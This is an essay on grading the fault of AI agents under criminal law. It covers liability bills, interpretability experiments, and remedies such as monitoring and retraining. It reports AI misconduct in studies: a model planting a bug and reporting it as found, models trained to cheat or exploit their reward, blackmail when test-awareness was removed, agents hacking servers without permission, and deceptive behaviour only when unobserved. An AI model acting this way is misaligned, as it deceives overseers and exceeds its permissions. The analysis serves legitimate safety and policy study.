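Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that operators and developers would be criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the standards in more detail. They apply to companies and people, not to the agents themselves as the headline suggests.

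A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. This standard is close to negligence, a lower grade of fault than the present statute requires for a conviction over damage. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skill when the attack happened, so it could hardly deny knowing of the risk, and such a case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that the heads of AI companies could face prison. Anyone who shares Alexander and Ferzan's view of negligence would object to imprisoning an executive for a danger he had never thought of.

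MeriTalk describes the standard for operators as covering those who knowingly run an agent "that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. Read literally, this requires the agent, not the operator, to be reckless. A court would have to decide whether the agent was aware of the risk before it could convict the operator, and an operator whose agent did the same damage through an innocent mistake would go free. Hawley's own summary suggests the more ordinary meaning, that the operator must be reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". The text should settle which meaning applies before Congress votes.

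The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) appeared. The law firm also noted that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause may determine which company pays for a loss, but it cannot transfer criminal fault from a reckless developer to its customer.

Other bills do not address state of mind. Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin had earlier proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product-liability claims, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A House bill would have the government's standards agency write security standards for agents, which would be voluntary for most organisations (Axios, *New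 bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

A second House bill would do more to help investigators grade an agent's conduct. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights. With the weights and logs, investigators could rerun the agent with one fact changed instead of relying on the developer's account of what the agent knew.

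## Where the concepts fail for machines

If Congress passed the AI Agent Accountability Act with the wording MeriTalk describes, a court might have to decide whether an AI agent had been reckless. The operator's lawyer could object that recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk, and that a program isn't conscious of anything. The drafters of the definitions of fault also assumed a human defendant, who lives one life in one body, keeps roughly the same aims from day to day, thinks and acts at the same time, and usually could have behaved better.

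If one of these assumptions is false, it may be unfair to blame the agent or impossible to grade what it did. These problems are separate. A guard dog that bites a visitor has done something different from a dog that knocks him over while chasing a ball. The owner needs to know which happened, though hardly anyone thinks either dog deserves blame. A developer that grades incidents is in much the same position.

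| Assumption about the wrongdoer | How AI systems strain it | Does blame survive? | Does classification survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is conscious | nobody knows whether they have experiences | disputed | yes, if awareness means that information is available for reasoning |
| It had a fair chance to do otherwise | training shaped its values | doubtful | yes, unless it had no alternative |
| It is one lasting individual | one model runs as many copies and plays many characters | doubtful | yes, if each run gets its own grade |
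| Its aims are stable | identical runs end differently | not for random slips | partly |
| It thinks and acts at the same time | training forms a disposition that appears later | doubtful | not when a trained habit runs without awareness |

### Disregarding a risk without feeling anything

Philosophers distinguish two senses of consciousness. *Phenomenal consciousness* is having experiences, such as dread on seeing a lorry come round the bend. *Access consciousness* is having information available for reasoning and for deciding what to say or do. On a functional reading of recklessness, only access consciousness matters, so an agent consciously disregards a risk if it represented the risk, could use that representation in choosing what to do, and went ahead.

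The reason for ranking recklessness above negligence still holds under this reading, because it doesn't depend on how a thought feels. A driver who thinks of oncoming traffic can hold back because of that thought, while a driver who never thinks of it can't.

A system can contain information that it cannot use in reasoning. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, can guess where an object is although they say they see nothing there. If a man with blindsight reversed his car into a cyclist on his blind side, it would be odd to call him reckless just because his brain had registered her. Similarly, a probe that finds a representation of a danger in a model's activations doesn't show that the model could reason about the danger.

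Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for this difference inside Anthropic's Claude models. They started from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing is automatic, and that a person becomes aware of something when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a model is ready to say. For each layer of the model they calculated a matrix

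> J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h stands for the activations at that layer and h_final for the activations at the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. J therefore measures how a small change midway through the model would alter what it goes on to write. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix that the model uses to score words, gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts, because they wanted the words that a model is generally ready to say rather than those it happens to say in one context.

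The concepts that the lens picks out account for only a small part of a model's activity, but the model seems to reason with them. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in the part of its activations that the lens picks out. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. Yet it went on writing fluent Spanish. The model evidently used one representation of the language to answer questions and another to choose its next word.

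Another experiment concerns the ability to hold back. The model read a passage that implied a country without naming it, and then had to name a different country. Removing the implied country from the early layers of the workspace made the model fail about five times as often, although it could still name the implied country when asked. So the model seems to need a concept in its workspace to resist an automatic response to it. An aware driver is more culpable than an oblivious one for much the same reason, since awareness makes it possible to hold back.

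The lens could therefore help a reviewer tell recklessness from negligence. If it showed that the loan model's information about ethnicity never reached the workspace, the case for a low grade of fault would be stronger. In a more damning example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model's text mentioned deception.

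The lens produces a list of single words without showing how they fit together. "Outage" and "maintenance" might reflect the thought that a line will fail, or the thought that recent repairs have made it safe. The list contains no probabilities, so a reader could not use it to distinguish agent B, which was 99% sure of the outage, from agent C. Gurnee and colleagues also found readouts that they could not interpret.

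Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory of the brain, think the parallel is real but incomplete (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). They note that the human workspace relies on activity that loops back through the brain, whereas a model passes information through its layers once for each word. No one has fully shown that information enters the model's workspace all at once, as it does in people. Claude also has no body, no pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of events. None of this affects whether Claude took account of a risk. Dehaene and Naccache have a stake in the theory, and they exchanged drafts and ideas for experiments with the Anthropic team, so their favourable view is not wholly independent.

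Some global workspace theorists think that a piece of information is conscious when it enters the workspace, and that there is nothing further to explain. Other theorists think that experience is something more, or that it depends on biology. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this question. If the other theorists are right, it may make no sense to condemn a model, because there is nobody there to deserve it. But a deliberately planted bug would still differ from an honest error in the code, and the developer would still need to record the difference.

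### Values that others shaped

Criminal law is fairest to people who had notice of the rules and a real chance to obey them. Hart's capacity condition covers the ability to notice a danger, but an agent may notice a danger and still not care, because of values it never chose. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib point out in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that an AI system's goals come from its pretraining, later training, instructions, users' prompts and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes them all. The model therefore did not choose its values, and in a sense no human chose them either.

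People don't choose their upbringing, just as models don't choose their training, and courts seldom excuse a thief because thieves raised him. But a person has years to question what his parents taught him. A deployed model's weights normally don't change between conversations, so a rebuke in one gives it no notice in the next. Within a single run, though, the model can have ample notice from the developer's rules, the operator's instructions and any warnings it comes across.

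The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists manipulating the brain of a man called Plum so that he reasons selfishly. Plum then kills a woman for his own advantage. Pereboom thinks that Plum is not morally responsible, and that neither are ordinary people, because their characters also result from causes beyond their control. Many philosophers reject the comparison with ordinary people, but both sides can agree that Plum killed on purpose, because he wanted her dead and acted to bring it about. The origin of an agent's values can therefore remove blame without changing the grade of fault.

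The grade is in doubt only when an agent had no alternative. An operator or attacker can write the opening words of a model's answer and leave the model to continue. Those words are not the model's act, just as a blow is not the act of a man whose arm someone else swung. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, on questions with no agreed answer. Immediately afterwards, the lens showed the word "BUT" much more strongly than in comparison cases. The model still argued for the imposed choice 88% of the time, and it ended its answer 11% of the time. Because stopping was an alternative, a reviewer could grade what the model wrote after the imposed words, though it had little reason to resist on such open questions.

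A developer can also give a model something like notice by training it to think of a rule at the right moment. Gurnee and colleagues took partial records of tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical principles. They then tested the model without that question. When it had to report on work in which an agent had faked a software bug, the training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means open admission and 1 means presenting the fake as real. When the researchers removed the ethical concepts from the model's activations, the score rose to 0.22.

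Training a model to reflect can raise the grade of fault for the harm it still does. Suppose a model lies in 10 reports out of 100 without ever considering honesty, and after the training it lies in 2 out of 100, each time with "honest" in its workspace. The earlier lies look like carelessness and the later ones like knowing deception, although the trained model lies much less often. A developer that compared models only by their worst grade would have a reason not to teach them to reflect, so it also needs to compare the number of harms.

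### Copies and characters

A court can usually assume that the defendant is the person who did the act. Arbel and colleagues illustrate how this assumption can fail with a story set in 2030. A homeowner accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, none of the rest admits to the decision, and it isn't clear how many agents there were.

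They separate two tasks the law will face. *Thin identity* links an AI system's act to a human who can answer for it. *Thick identity* picks out the AI actors themselves, as units with stable and coherent goals. They doubt that a set of weights, a running copy or a single thread reliably forms such a unit.

A grade of fault concerns one act, which makes it easier to choose between grading the run and grading the weights. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same weights, yet some joined knowing that they had no permission, and one decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out. Grading the weights would make them both guilty and innocent of the same thing. What an agent had read and concluded about its situation existed only in its own run, so the grade should apply to the run. The weights should instead be assigned a rate of how often runs of that kind go wrong,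 which the developer can use to decide whether to retrain the model.

Characters complicate this, because a model can speak as a pirate, a demon or a cynical trader. Gurnee and colleagues examined Sonnet 4.5 when it played 40 characters and in 12 long conversations where its usual manner had gradually slipped. In both settings, the lens often showed "disclaimer" and "fictional" at the start of the model's turn, though the word "disclaimer" appeared nowhere in the conversations. The lens did not show these words when the model spoke as itself, or in the same model before its training as an assistant. The researchers interpret this as the model keeping track that it is playing a part.

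If a model plays characters as an actor does, a villain's wish to cause a blackout no more belongs to the model than Macbeth's ambition belongs to the actor. But an actor who knows that his dagger is real is responsible for using it. An agent that plays a saboteur while holding real controls should therefore be graded by what its run represented about the controls. If it represented them as fake, it made a mistake of fact, which may have been careless. If it represented them as real, the role explains its conduct but does not lower the grade of fault.

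Grading each run is hardest when copies know different things. One copy might learn that a server belongs to a real company, while another copy that was never told this attacks the server. Courts sometimes pool what a company's employees know, but pooling here would treat the attacking copy as knowing something it had no means of using. It is better to treat each run as knowing only what it read, and to ask separately whether the other copy should have passed on what it learned. When copies post to a shared message board, as the Hugging Face agents did, the logs can show which messages each copy read.

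Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, the "Algorithmic Corporation", which people would own and AI systems would run. It could act only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The managing AIs would need its money and computing power for their own goals, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Corporations that chose badly would lose their resources and disappear. The certificate would help a victim find an owner to sue if the law made the scheme compulsory. But the certificate would not show what any copy of an AI believed when it acted, so a reviewer would still have to grade the fault in each run.

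Blame is even harder to apply to AI systems, because a penalty must fall on something that lasts, and neither a single run nor the weights make a suitable target, as Krook noted. Gervais and Nay add that agents can "shape shift into other instantiations". The Algorithmic Corporation is meant to provide a lasting target, but it depends on AI systems having goals stable enough for incentives to work.

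### Harm in three runs out of a hundred

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how steady those goals are. They asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically, and used a standard way of splitting errors:

> error = bias² + variance

An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left has bias, and one whose arrows scatter around the bullseye has variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error incoherence*. A score of 0 means a model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. The researchers usually ran each question at least 30 times.

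| Task | What the model had to do | What they compared across runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | answer multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge | the probabilities it gave to the answers |
| SWE-bench | fix faults in real software | which automated tests its code passed |
| Model-Written Evals | answer questions about AI risk | its choices or, for open answers, how much the text varied |
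| Simulated optimiser | take steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function | how far it ended from that point |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, and trained small models of their own for the simulated optimiser. Across the tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. Even among answers to the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the trend was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

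Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and seemed less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. As the simulated optimisers grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues expect that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

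If so, agents like B and C, or agents with no discernible fault, would cause far more harm than agents like A. But Hägele and colleagues did this research in the summer of 2025, and newer models can work on much longer tasks. Most of the errors were wrong answers, not harms. The method also needs a known correct answer, so it provides little evidence about hidden aims.

Incoherence also fails to distinguish accidental from intended harm when the harm is rare. Suppose a run's outcome counts as 1 if it causes an outage and 0 if it doesn't, and outages happen with probability *p*. Using squared error, as Hägele and colleagues did for the coding tasks, the average error is *p*. The average outcome is also *p*, so bias² is *p*² and variance is *p* − *p*². Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is therefore (*p* − *p*²)/*p*, or 1 − *p*. At an outage rate of 3%, it is 97%. A model that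 fumbled a command three times in a hundred would get this score, but so would one that carefully planned sabotage three times in a hundred and worked honestly otherwise, so varying outcomes do not show that the agent had no aim in a particular run.

The experiments of Gervais and Nay support distinguishing between holding to a task and erring consistently. An agent can hold firmly to the task it was given and still go wrong in a different way each time. Even the web-server agents that gave up named the obstacle instead of substituting an easier task.

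Suppose a developer runs the power-grid agent 100 times on an identical prompt, and three runs overload the line. No grade fits the model as a whole. It can hardly have wanted an outage that it avoided 97 times. The 97 clean runs suggest negligence, because they show that it could avoid the harm. But a person's lapse can often be traced to something beforehand, such as a lost night's sleep or a phone on the passenger seat. The hundred runs were identical until the software drew a random number to choose a word. If the model gave "check the records" a 97% chance and "reroute now" a 3% chance, the three harmful runs involved no earlier mistake that the other 97 avoided.

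Reading each run from the point where it diverged solves part of the problem. In one bad run, the model might write that the line could fail but the gain is worth it, which is reckless. In another, it might plan the outage and so act purposely. People don't choose which thoughts occur to them either, and the law judges them only on what they do next, so it doesn't matter that a random draw started the model's thought.

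An agent's reasoning can't reveal a grade of fault when the harmful act is itself a random draw from the model's possible outputs, as when the agent types line 47 instead of line 74 and nothing in its reasoning concerns the choice. Awareness played no part in the error, and it makes little sense to say the agent should have noticed if it had no later chance to check. A grade for that run isn't worth recording, which leaves only the rate of such errors. A developer that knows the rate can still be at fault, like a contractor who knows how often workers fall.

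Legal standards for outward conduct avoid this difficulty. Rane argues that erratic behaviour does not excuse a person, an AI model or the people responsible for the model, and cites a Canadian tribunal that held an airline responsible for false information its chatbot had made up, regardless of why the chatbot did so. That is a good rule for deciding who pays, but it treats sabotage and a typing error alike, so it can't replace a classification.

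Measuring the rate of harm takes many runs. If a system causes harm in three of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%.

Hägele and colleagues also found a way to tell random error from systematic error. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. They warn that an agent usually can't undo an action and try again. Copies of the agent could still vote before an irreversible step. If each copy independently makes the wrong choice 3% of the time, a majority of three does so only about 0.26% of the time. If voting barely reduced the harm, the copies would probably share a defect that the developer could look for.

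### Dispositions formed in training

A guilty act and a guilty mind must normally coincide. A man who plans to kill his neighbour, drops the idea, and runs him over by accident a year later is not a murderer. Courts have stretched the rule a little. In *Thabo Meli v R* (1954), several men struck their victim, thought he was dead, and rolled him over a cliff to make the death look like an accident. He was still alive and died of exposure. The men argued that they had no intention to kill when they moved what they took to be a corpse, but the court treated the whole plan as one act and upheld their murder convictions.

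Training may give a model a harmful disposition months before anything triggers it, and no court could treat training and deployment as one act by the model. In some cases a court would not need to, because the disposition appears again when the model acts. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. It first learned from invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then practised on such tasks, and then went through safety training. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program to check credit-card numbers, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words already appeared after training on the documents alone. Practice strengthened them, and safety training only partly removed them. A normally trained model showed almost none.

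A lasting disposition is still not an intention to do a particular thing. Another model, trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, had "reward" and "bias" in its workspace on unrelated requests such as simple sums, but that doesn't mean it did the sums with a guilty mind. Thinking of a crime isn't the same as intending one either. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" before the model replied, but it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs.

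An investigator can test whether a thought contributed to an act by removing the thought and seeing whether the conduct changes. In the blackmail test, the lens also showed words such as "fictional", which suggested that the model suspected a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed those concepts, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its suspicion had been part of the reason it behaved well. The same method could show whether "fraud" helped to produce a particular piece of bad code. If it did, the guilty thought and the guilty act coincided, and the grade does not depend on when training put the thought there.

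The repair fails when training has made the harmful conduct automatic. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace, as choosing the next Spanish word does. If training has rewarded the power-grid agent for skipping checks so often that it now skips them without representing any danger, the agent is not aware of the risk, and the highest available grade for a resulting outage is negligence. Looking back to training doesn't raise the grade, because the model made no choice there.

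The fault of a person with a similar habit is easier to grade. Someone who has tailgated for twenty years may no longer think about the danger, but he probably did at first, and he could have stopped then. A developer that saves copies of a model during training could look for an earlier copy that still represented the danger. Finding one would help explain the habit, but that copy did not cause the outage, and the later copy was no more aware of the danger because an earlier one had represented it.

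The legal scale ranks harmful habits in the wrong order. The more thoroughly training instils such a habit, the less the agent has to think about it and the lower its grade of fault, although the habit becomes more dangerous and probably harder to remove. DeepMind's test of intrinsic reasons works better here, because the agent that skips checks fails it whether or not it was aware of anything. A reviewer should therefore ask where the cause lies even after settling on a low grade.

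## Blame or prevention: what the grades are for

Criminal courts grade fault to decide whether to punish someone and how severely, so a case normally ends if the court finds that the cause was nobody's fault. A developer grades an incident to prevent the next one, so the grades help only if they point to something the developer can change.

### Why punishment depends on state of mind

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) review the usual reasons for punishing people before deciding against punishing machines. One is *desert*, the idea that wrongdoers should get what they are due. Desert depends directly on state of mind, since someone who runs a man over deliberately deserves worse than someone whose brakes failed. It also limits how severely people should be punished. Nobody deserves to die for jaywalking, even though executing jaywalkers might save lives by discouraging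 dangerous crossings.

*Deterrence* depends on state of mind for a different reason. A threat can influence someone who is considering a crime, but has much less effect on someone who doesn't realise he is about to do harm. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham concluded that punishing children and the insane was pointless. Hart replied that punishing them might still make other people more likely to obey the law, for example by removing the hope of escaping punishment with a false plea of insanity.

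*Incapacitation* means keeping an offender from committing further crimes, usually by locking him up. It requires only a prediction of how dangerous he is, and his state of mind is one piece of evidence for that. A driver with uncontrolled seizures may be a greater threat to strangers than a woman who murdered her only enemy. *Reform* requires knowing what led to the offence, because a careless driver needs different treatment from one who aims at cyclists. A conviction also expresses public condemnation and shows the victim that the state takes the wrong seriously, a message that would be out of place after a pure accident.

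Incapacitation and reform apply to AI with little controversy. A developer can withdraw or retrain a model without anyone deciding whether the model deserves it. Under Hart's definition, either step would be punishment only if it were unpleasant and a legal authority imposed it on an offender for breaking a legal rule. The dispute about punishing machines is therefore mostly about desert, deterrence and condemnation.

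### Wanting someone to blame

People who suffer harm usually want a deserving culprit punished as well as the damage repaired. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* argues that autonomous machines will often leave this want unsatisfied as they take over more work and do more harm. A machine probably lacks the mental capacities that blame requires, and its makers will often have neither intended nor foreseen what it did. People will then look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it, which Danaher calls a *retribution gap*.

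His evidence for the first step comes from psychology. People readily see an agent behind an event even when there isn't one, and in experiments they will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's norms. Even those who say they favour deterrence tend to set penalties by how blameworthy the offender is. Compensation is easier, since victims can be paid through strict liability or a public insurance fund without anyone being found at fault.

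The step about makers is less secure. Danaher thinks that only intention, recklessness and gross negligence deserve retributive blame, and that in a large team each person bears very little of any blame there is. That fits a robot whose learned behaviour surprises everyone, but it fits the breaches of 2026 less well, because people had decided how to isolate the tests, and those decisions can be graded for fault. Danaher allows for such cases, since he claims only that blaming makers becomes harder as machines act more independently.

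People may blame the machine itself. Danaher's example is Basil Fawlty, the television hotelier who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Experiments have found that people hold a robot more responsible the more autonomous it is, and less responsible if it explains what it is doing. But Danaher argues that punishing a machine because people blame it would only trick them into thinking they had found a culprit. It would also give companies a reason to build machines that attract the blame the companies deserve.

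Another solution is to make senior managers answer for their company's robots, as military commanders may answer for their troops. Danaher warns against this with the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed after the Second World War for atrocities by soldiers he had allegedly lost contact with. Such a rule gives people someone to blame, but that person may have done nothing wrong. It could also discourage useful robots, and it would be hard to apply to software built by a loose network of volunteers.

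A strict believer in desert might say that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this as a point about justice but worries about how frustrated people will react, for example by finding scapegoats or losing faith in the courts. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) challenges the desire for retribution with a debunking argument, which tries to undermine an intuition by explaining where it came from. If our ancestors acquired a desire for revenge because it kept neighbours in line, the strength of that desire is poor evidence that anyone deserves to suffer. Even if this argument succeeded, people would still want revenge, so the practical worry would remain.

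A recent British survey suggests that the gap may be narrower than Danaher feared. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the public who was most responsible for such incidents.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the system | 56% |
| Individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
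| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

These answers add up to 99%, so either YouGov did not offer the AI itself as an option or almost nobody chose it. On prevention, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage by their systems, 61% wanted stricter regulation of testing, and 42% wanted independent audits before deployment. Only 24% favoured self-regulation. People can hold a company most responsible without wanting revenge on it, though, and their answers might differ after a death.

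Experiments specifically about punishing AI give a less clear picture. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe studies by Lima and colleagues in which participants wanted to punish AI systems but doubted this would work as retribution or deterrence. Participants thought punishment could at most reform the system, and most would not grant an AI the assets or independence that a punishment might take away. In another experiment, people gave up some of their own money so that a computer program that had cheated them would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues think a victim may remain dissatisfied if the law punishes the wrong party or uses a punishment that means nothing to the victim. They call this the *satisfaction gap* and say there is too little research to estimate its size.

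### Punishing the machine or changing its sums

In 2015, Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper. Artists had given it $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online black market, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, which a gallery put on display. The police later returned everything except the drugs. Abbott and Sarch use the case to ask what a conviction would achieve if nobody behind such a program were at fault.

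Punishing an AI system would not deter other programs, because they don't follow court cases, but it might deter people. If a court could order an AI system destroyed, its owner would lose the income from it, so developers and owners would have a reason to build safer ones. This resembles Hart's reply to Bentham, because the punishment works on someone other than the offender, though the owner might be innocent. A conviction might also comfort victims and keep the law consistent with the views of a public that blames machines. But Abbott and Sarch warn that punishing to satisfy public anger comes close to mob justice, which is another reason they prefer civil liability.

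In *'Hard AI Crime'*, the legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) would give up on blame and try to deter the machine itself. Economists have long modelled criminals as people who compare the gain from a crime with the expected penalty. Real criminals are often too impulsive to make this comparison, and punishing people purely to influence others treats them as tools. Neither objection applies to a program that maximises a score and has no moral rights, which Nerantzi and Sartor call a *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.

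In one example, a trading agent can earn 2 units honestly or 10 by manipulating the market. There is a 20% chance that someone detects the manipulation, and detection would damage the firm's reputation by 2 units.

> without a penalty: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6
>
> with a penalty of 100: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (8 − 100) = −10.4

Without a penalty the agent manipulates the market, and in this example any penalty above 38 would be enough to make it trade honestly. But this calculation uses the agent's own estimate of the chance of detection. If that estimate were below about 8%, the agent would manipulate the market even with a penalty of 100. An agent that can tell when nobody is watching would therefore behave well only when observed, which is also the problem with a deceptively aligned system.

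In ordinary criminal law, intention helps to show how much blame a person deserves. Nerantzi and Sartor instead use it to identify conduct that a penalty can influence and to avoid discouraging useful activity. The power-grid agents show why this second purpose matters. Suppose every outage brings a penalty equal to the loss of 1,000. Agents B and C then expect to lose far more than they gain by rerouting, so both stop. D and E, with a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, expect to gain 4 and carry on, as they should. The penalty has these effects without anyone grading the agents' fault.

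An agent that valued an outage at 2,000 units would still cause one, so the penalty for sabotage has to be higher. But if the penalty were 10,000 for every outage, D and E would expect to lose 5 units and would refuse to use lines that were almost certainly sound. Applying the higher penalty only to outages the agent aims at solves the problem. On this reasoning, the boundary that matters for deterrence is between purpose and the lower grades of fault.

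Nerantzi and Sartor conceded in 2024 that agents of this kind were rare and mostly confined to laboratories. Today's language-model agents don't have a written utility function to which a developer could add a fine. The nearest equivalent is a penalty during training, and the model may respond by hiding the penalized conduct.

Their alternative is an agent that uses a separate module to rule out illegal actions before comparing the rest. They also suggest a mixture, which would forbid killing outright and count lesser offences heavily against an action. They would require deployers to maintain one of these mechanisms where the technology exists, but leave open whether failing to do so should be a crime. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law's *ai crime* project goes further and regards only the people who omit such a mechanism, or who delegate carelessly to an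 agent, as candidates for punishment.

### From grades to remedies

Shah and colleagues propose two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to improve the developer's oversight of the model and use that oversight to train better behaviour. The second is to monitor the model and limit its access, as a company would with an employee it doesn't trust, which should contain the model if training fails. For mistakes, they suggest improving the model's capabilities, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically, and releasing it in stages. They expect mistakes to cause severe harm less often than misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well when nothing is trying to defeat it.

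The legal grades allow a finer match between causes and remedies.

| Grade | What probably went wrong | What to try first | How the remedy could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | the system has an aim that its developer did not want | cut its access, then retrain it under better oversight | it recognises the training and pretends to change |
| Knowledge | it gives the harm too little weight | block the action, and train it on cases where the harm outweighs the gain | it learns only the training cases |
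| Recklessness | it gives the harm too little weight, or explains the danger away | the same, plus a limit on the risk it may take without asking | it reports risks just under the limit |
| Negligence | it could have found the danger but did not look | automatic checks, and training that rewards looking | it looks but ignores what it finds |
| No fault | it lacked information or ability | better information, more capability, lower stakes | nobody had the information |

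The table is useful only if neighbouring grades respond to different remedies. We can test this roughly with the power-grid example by assuming that the maintenance records would have shown the fault to every agent except E, and asking which remedies would have prevented each agent's outage.

| Remedy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reminder to check the records | no | no | in some versions | yes | no |
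| A block when the agent reports a risk above 0.5% | no, if it lies | yes | yes | no | no |
| Training it to count the full loss | only if this removes its aim | yes | yes | no | no |
| An automatic check that blocks lines with a recorded fault | on that line | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An engineer's inspection of the line | on that line | yes | yes | yes | yes |

B and C differ only in the first row. B would learn nothing new from a reminder, while C would learn that an outage was nearly certain and would stop if it counted an outage as a loss of at least about 5 units. Claude Mythos 5 behaved like the C that stops in Anthropic's replays once it was explicit in the transcript that the host was live. Conclusive information can therefore stop some reckless agents, but it is often unavailable, and the other remedies work equally well on B and C. Because knowledge and recklessness mostly call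 for the same remedies, a developer loses little by merging the two grades.

Recklessness and negligence differ more. Either a limit on reported risk or a change in priorities would have stopped C, but neither would have stopped D, which had reasonable priorities and a low estimate of the risk. The evidence from real models is roughly consistent with this. Signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more aware of the danger but no less likely to act outside the test environment. Safety reminders tripled the rate of safe behaviour in the agents that Tang and colleagues tested, which suggests that many of those agents had been careless. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they support the distinction only weakly.

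The automatic check would have stopped B, C and D whatever grade a reviewer gave them, so a developer unsure of the grade could start there. Improving capability is the riskiest remedy if the grade is wrong. If reviewers record A's sabotage as a mistake and the developer responds by making the agent more capable, its next attempt at sabotage is more likely to succeed.

### Severity, frequency and detectability

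Engineers often rank failures without asking about fault. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, a method common in manufacturing, a team gives each possible failure three scores from 1 to 10, for how bad it would be, how often it occurs, and how hard it would be to detect in time. Many teams multiply the three scores and deal first with the failures that have the highest results.

Suppose that each power-grid agent keeps encountering lines like the one in the example, that A's sabotage works one time in a hundred, and that all the outages are equally bad. A conceals its aim, B and C write down their estimates before acting, and D's skipped check shows up in the log. E's log would show no sign of the problem, because the defect is hidden in the line.

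| Agent | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 9 | 504 |
| E | 8 | 5 | 9 | 360 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 3 | 240 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 3 | 240 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 2 | 80 |

The scores are invented, but they show how far the two scales can diverge. E did nothing wrong and still ranks above B and C. This makes sense for the grid's owner, because an unrecorded defect is a serious problem. It could mislead the agent's developer, since retraining E would achieve nothing. The ranking helps decide which failure to deal with first, and the grade of fault helps decide what to do about it.

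The product gives a rare catastrophe that nobody would see coming (10 × 1 × 10) the same score as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 5). Scoring only the damage done would also miss C's gambles the four times in five that the line held. But reviewers can count outages without deciding what a model believed, so they should agree more often on these scores than on grades of fault.

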